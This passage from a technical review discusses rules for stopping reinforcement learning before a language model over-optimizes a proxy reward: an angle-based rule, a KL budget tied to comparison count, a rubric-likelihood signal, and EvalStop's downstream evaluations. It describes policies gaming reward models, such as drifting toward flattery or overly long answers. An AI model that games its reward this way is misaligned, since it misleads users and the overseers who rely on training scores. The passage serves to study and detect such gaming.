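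$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert,$$

where $J$ is the policy's proxy reward, $R$ is the proxy's list of rewards (restricted to the directions in which a policy can move), and the left side is the proxy's gain per unit of change in the policy. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.) With $\theta = 30°$, the engineer stops when the proxy rises at less than half its maximum rate. The rate falls during training because frequencies can't go below zero, so later steps have to turn away from the proxy's direction.

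Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments without the rule. It never fell when they applied the rule, but the policy lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This loss occurs because the rule stops optimization when any true objective within the angle might decline, even if the actual one would have kept improving.

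If $\theta$ is too small, the rule may offer no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the reward model's training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. An estimate based on ordinary answers can be badly wrong. In the earlier example of a reward model trained on answers of 100 to 300 words, the proxy almost matches true quality over that range, so the estimated angle would be close to zero. The engineer would then stop only when the proxy stopped rising, well after the answers had become too long.

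A different rule limits how far the policy may move from its starting point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how this limit should depend on the number of comparisons, $M$, used to train the reward model. In their model, the quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. If the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy is at most $K$, the gain in true quality is at most

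$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the rest. At most, the policy can find the best relevant answer among those, and the expected maximum of $N$ normal variables grows like $\sqrt{2\log N}$. Moving farther than about $\log(pM)$ therefore gains nothing more and risks over-optimization. Ten times as many comparisons raise this budget by only 2.3.

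Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on $M$ of its choices, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached grew almost exactly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, though $\log M$ did nearly as well at 99.0%. The pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

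These experiments test how the best achievable gain grows with the data, and they needed the gold scores to find each peak. They don't test whether an engineer who set the budget in advance would have stopped near the peak. The formula also doesn't give a usable budget without $p$. With 300,000 comparisons, the budget is 12.6 if $p = 1$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 800,000 candidates, and 5.7 if $p = 0.001$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 800.

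The formula replaces the missing measurement with an assumption that the comparisons reflect the true objective, apart from random noise. If raters consistently prefer flattery, more comparisons teach the reward model that preference more precisely, and the formula allows the policy to move farther toward flattery. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

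Mahmoud and colleagues derive a stopping signal from the policy itself, without a judge. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate the probability the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric in its instructions. The average difference in log-probability per token shows how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it writes with the rubric.

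Within each of the four main runs, this signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and its peak fell within 100 steps of the panel's peak. That is useful when the training score gives no indication of when to stop, but it isn't precise. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's score peaked at step 250 of 475, so any guess between steps 150 and 350 would also have been within 100 steps.

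The signal depends on the assumption that answering as if one could read the rubric is the same as answering well. With the strong verifier, both the signal and the panel's score kept improving almost to the end of the medical run, although judges without the rubric preferred the starting policy. A rubric that omits a requirement distorts this signal in the same way as it distorts the score of a judge using the rubric.

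### Stopping on downstream evaluations

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate measurement to stop training automatically. The system is for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared computers. It evaluates each job at regular intervals on a downstream test, such as a benchmark, and ends the job after the score falls twice in a row, keeping the best checkpoint.

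EvalStop was tested in a simulator. In 60% of the runs against a reward model, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.1 to 0.3. In the other 40%, it rose to the end apart from noise. EvalStop caught 99% of the declining runs, and about 98% of the runs it ended were really declining. A rule that ended runs when the training loss levelled off caught only 38% of the declining runs and also ended a quarter of the healthy ones, because the loss levelled off at a similar point in both.

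In the simulations, when random noise in each evaluation had a standard deviation of 0.05, EvalStop still caught 89% of the declining runs, and 91% of the runs it stopped were declining. For a win rate near 60%, grading about 100 answers produces this much noise, and that many grades are affordable even from experts. With a standard deviation of 0.12, the noise from grading about 17 answers, the figures fell to 70% and 81%. The simulated declines were much larger than the fall from 60% to 55%, though, so grading 100 answers per checkpoint would not reliably detect a fall that small.

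The savings also depended on how often a run was evaluated. Evaluating after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%, since a run then has only about three evaluations. But more frequent evaluation also gives noise more chances to trigger the rule. If quality has levelled off and the noise is independent, any three successive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order. Stopping there does little harm if quality would have stayed level, but it loses later gains if the plateau is temporary, and the simulator contained no temporary plateaus.

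In the simulator, the evaluation score is true quality plus random noise, so the results don't show what happens when the evaluation and the training proxy share a bias. If the evaluation repeated part of the proxy's error, EvalStop would accurately detect the evaluation's peak, but that peak would come after true quality had peaked. In the strong verifier's medical run, EvalStop would have found almost no decline in the HealthBench scores. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is to replay the rule on records of real training runs. Those records would need trusted grades at several checkpoints, or the test would show only how well the rule finds the evaluation's peak.
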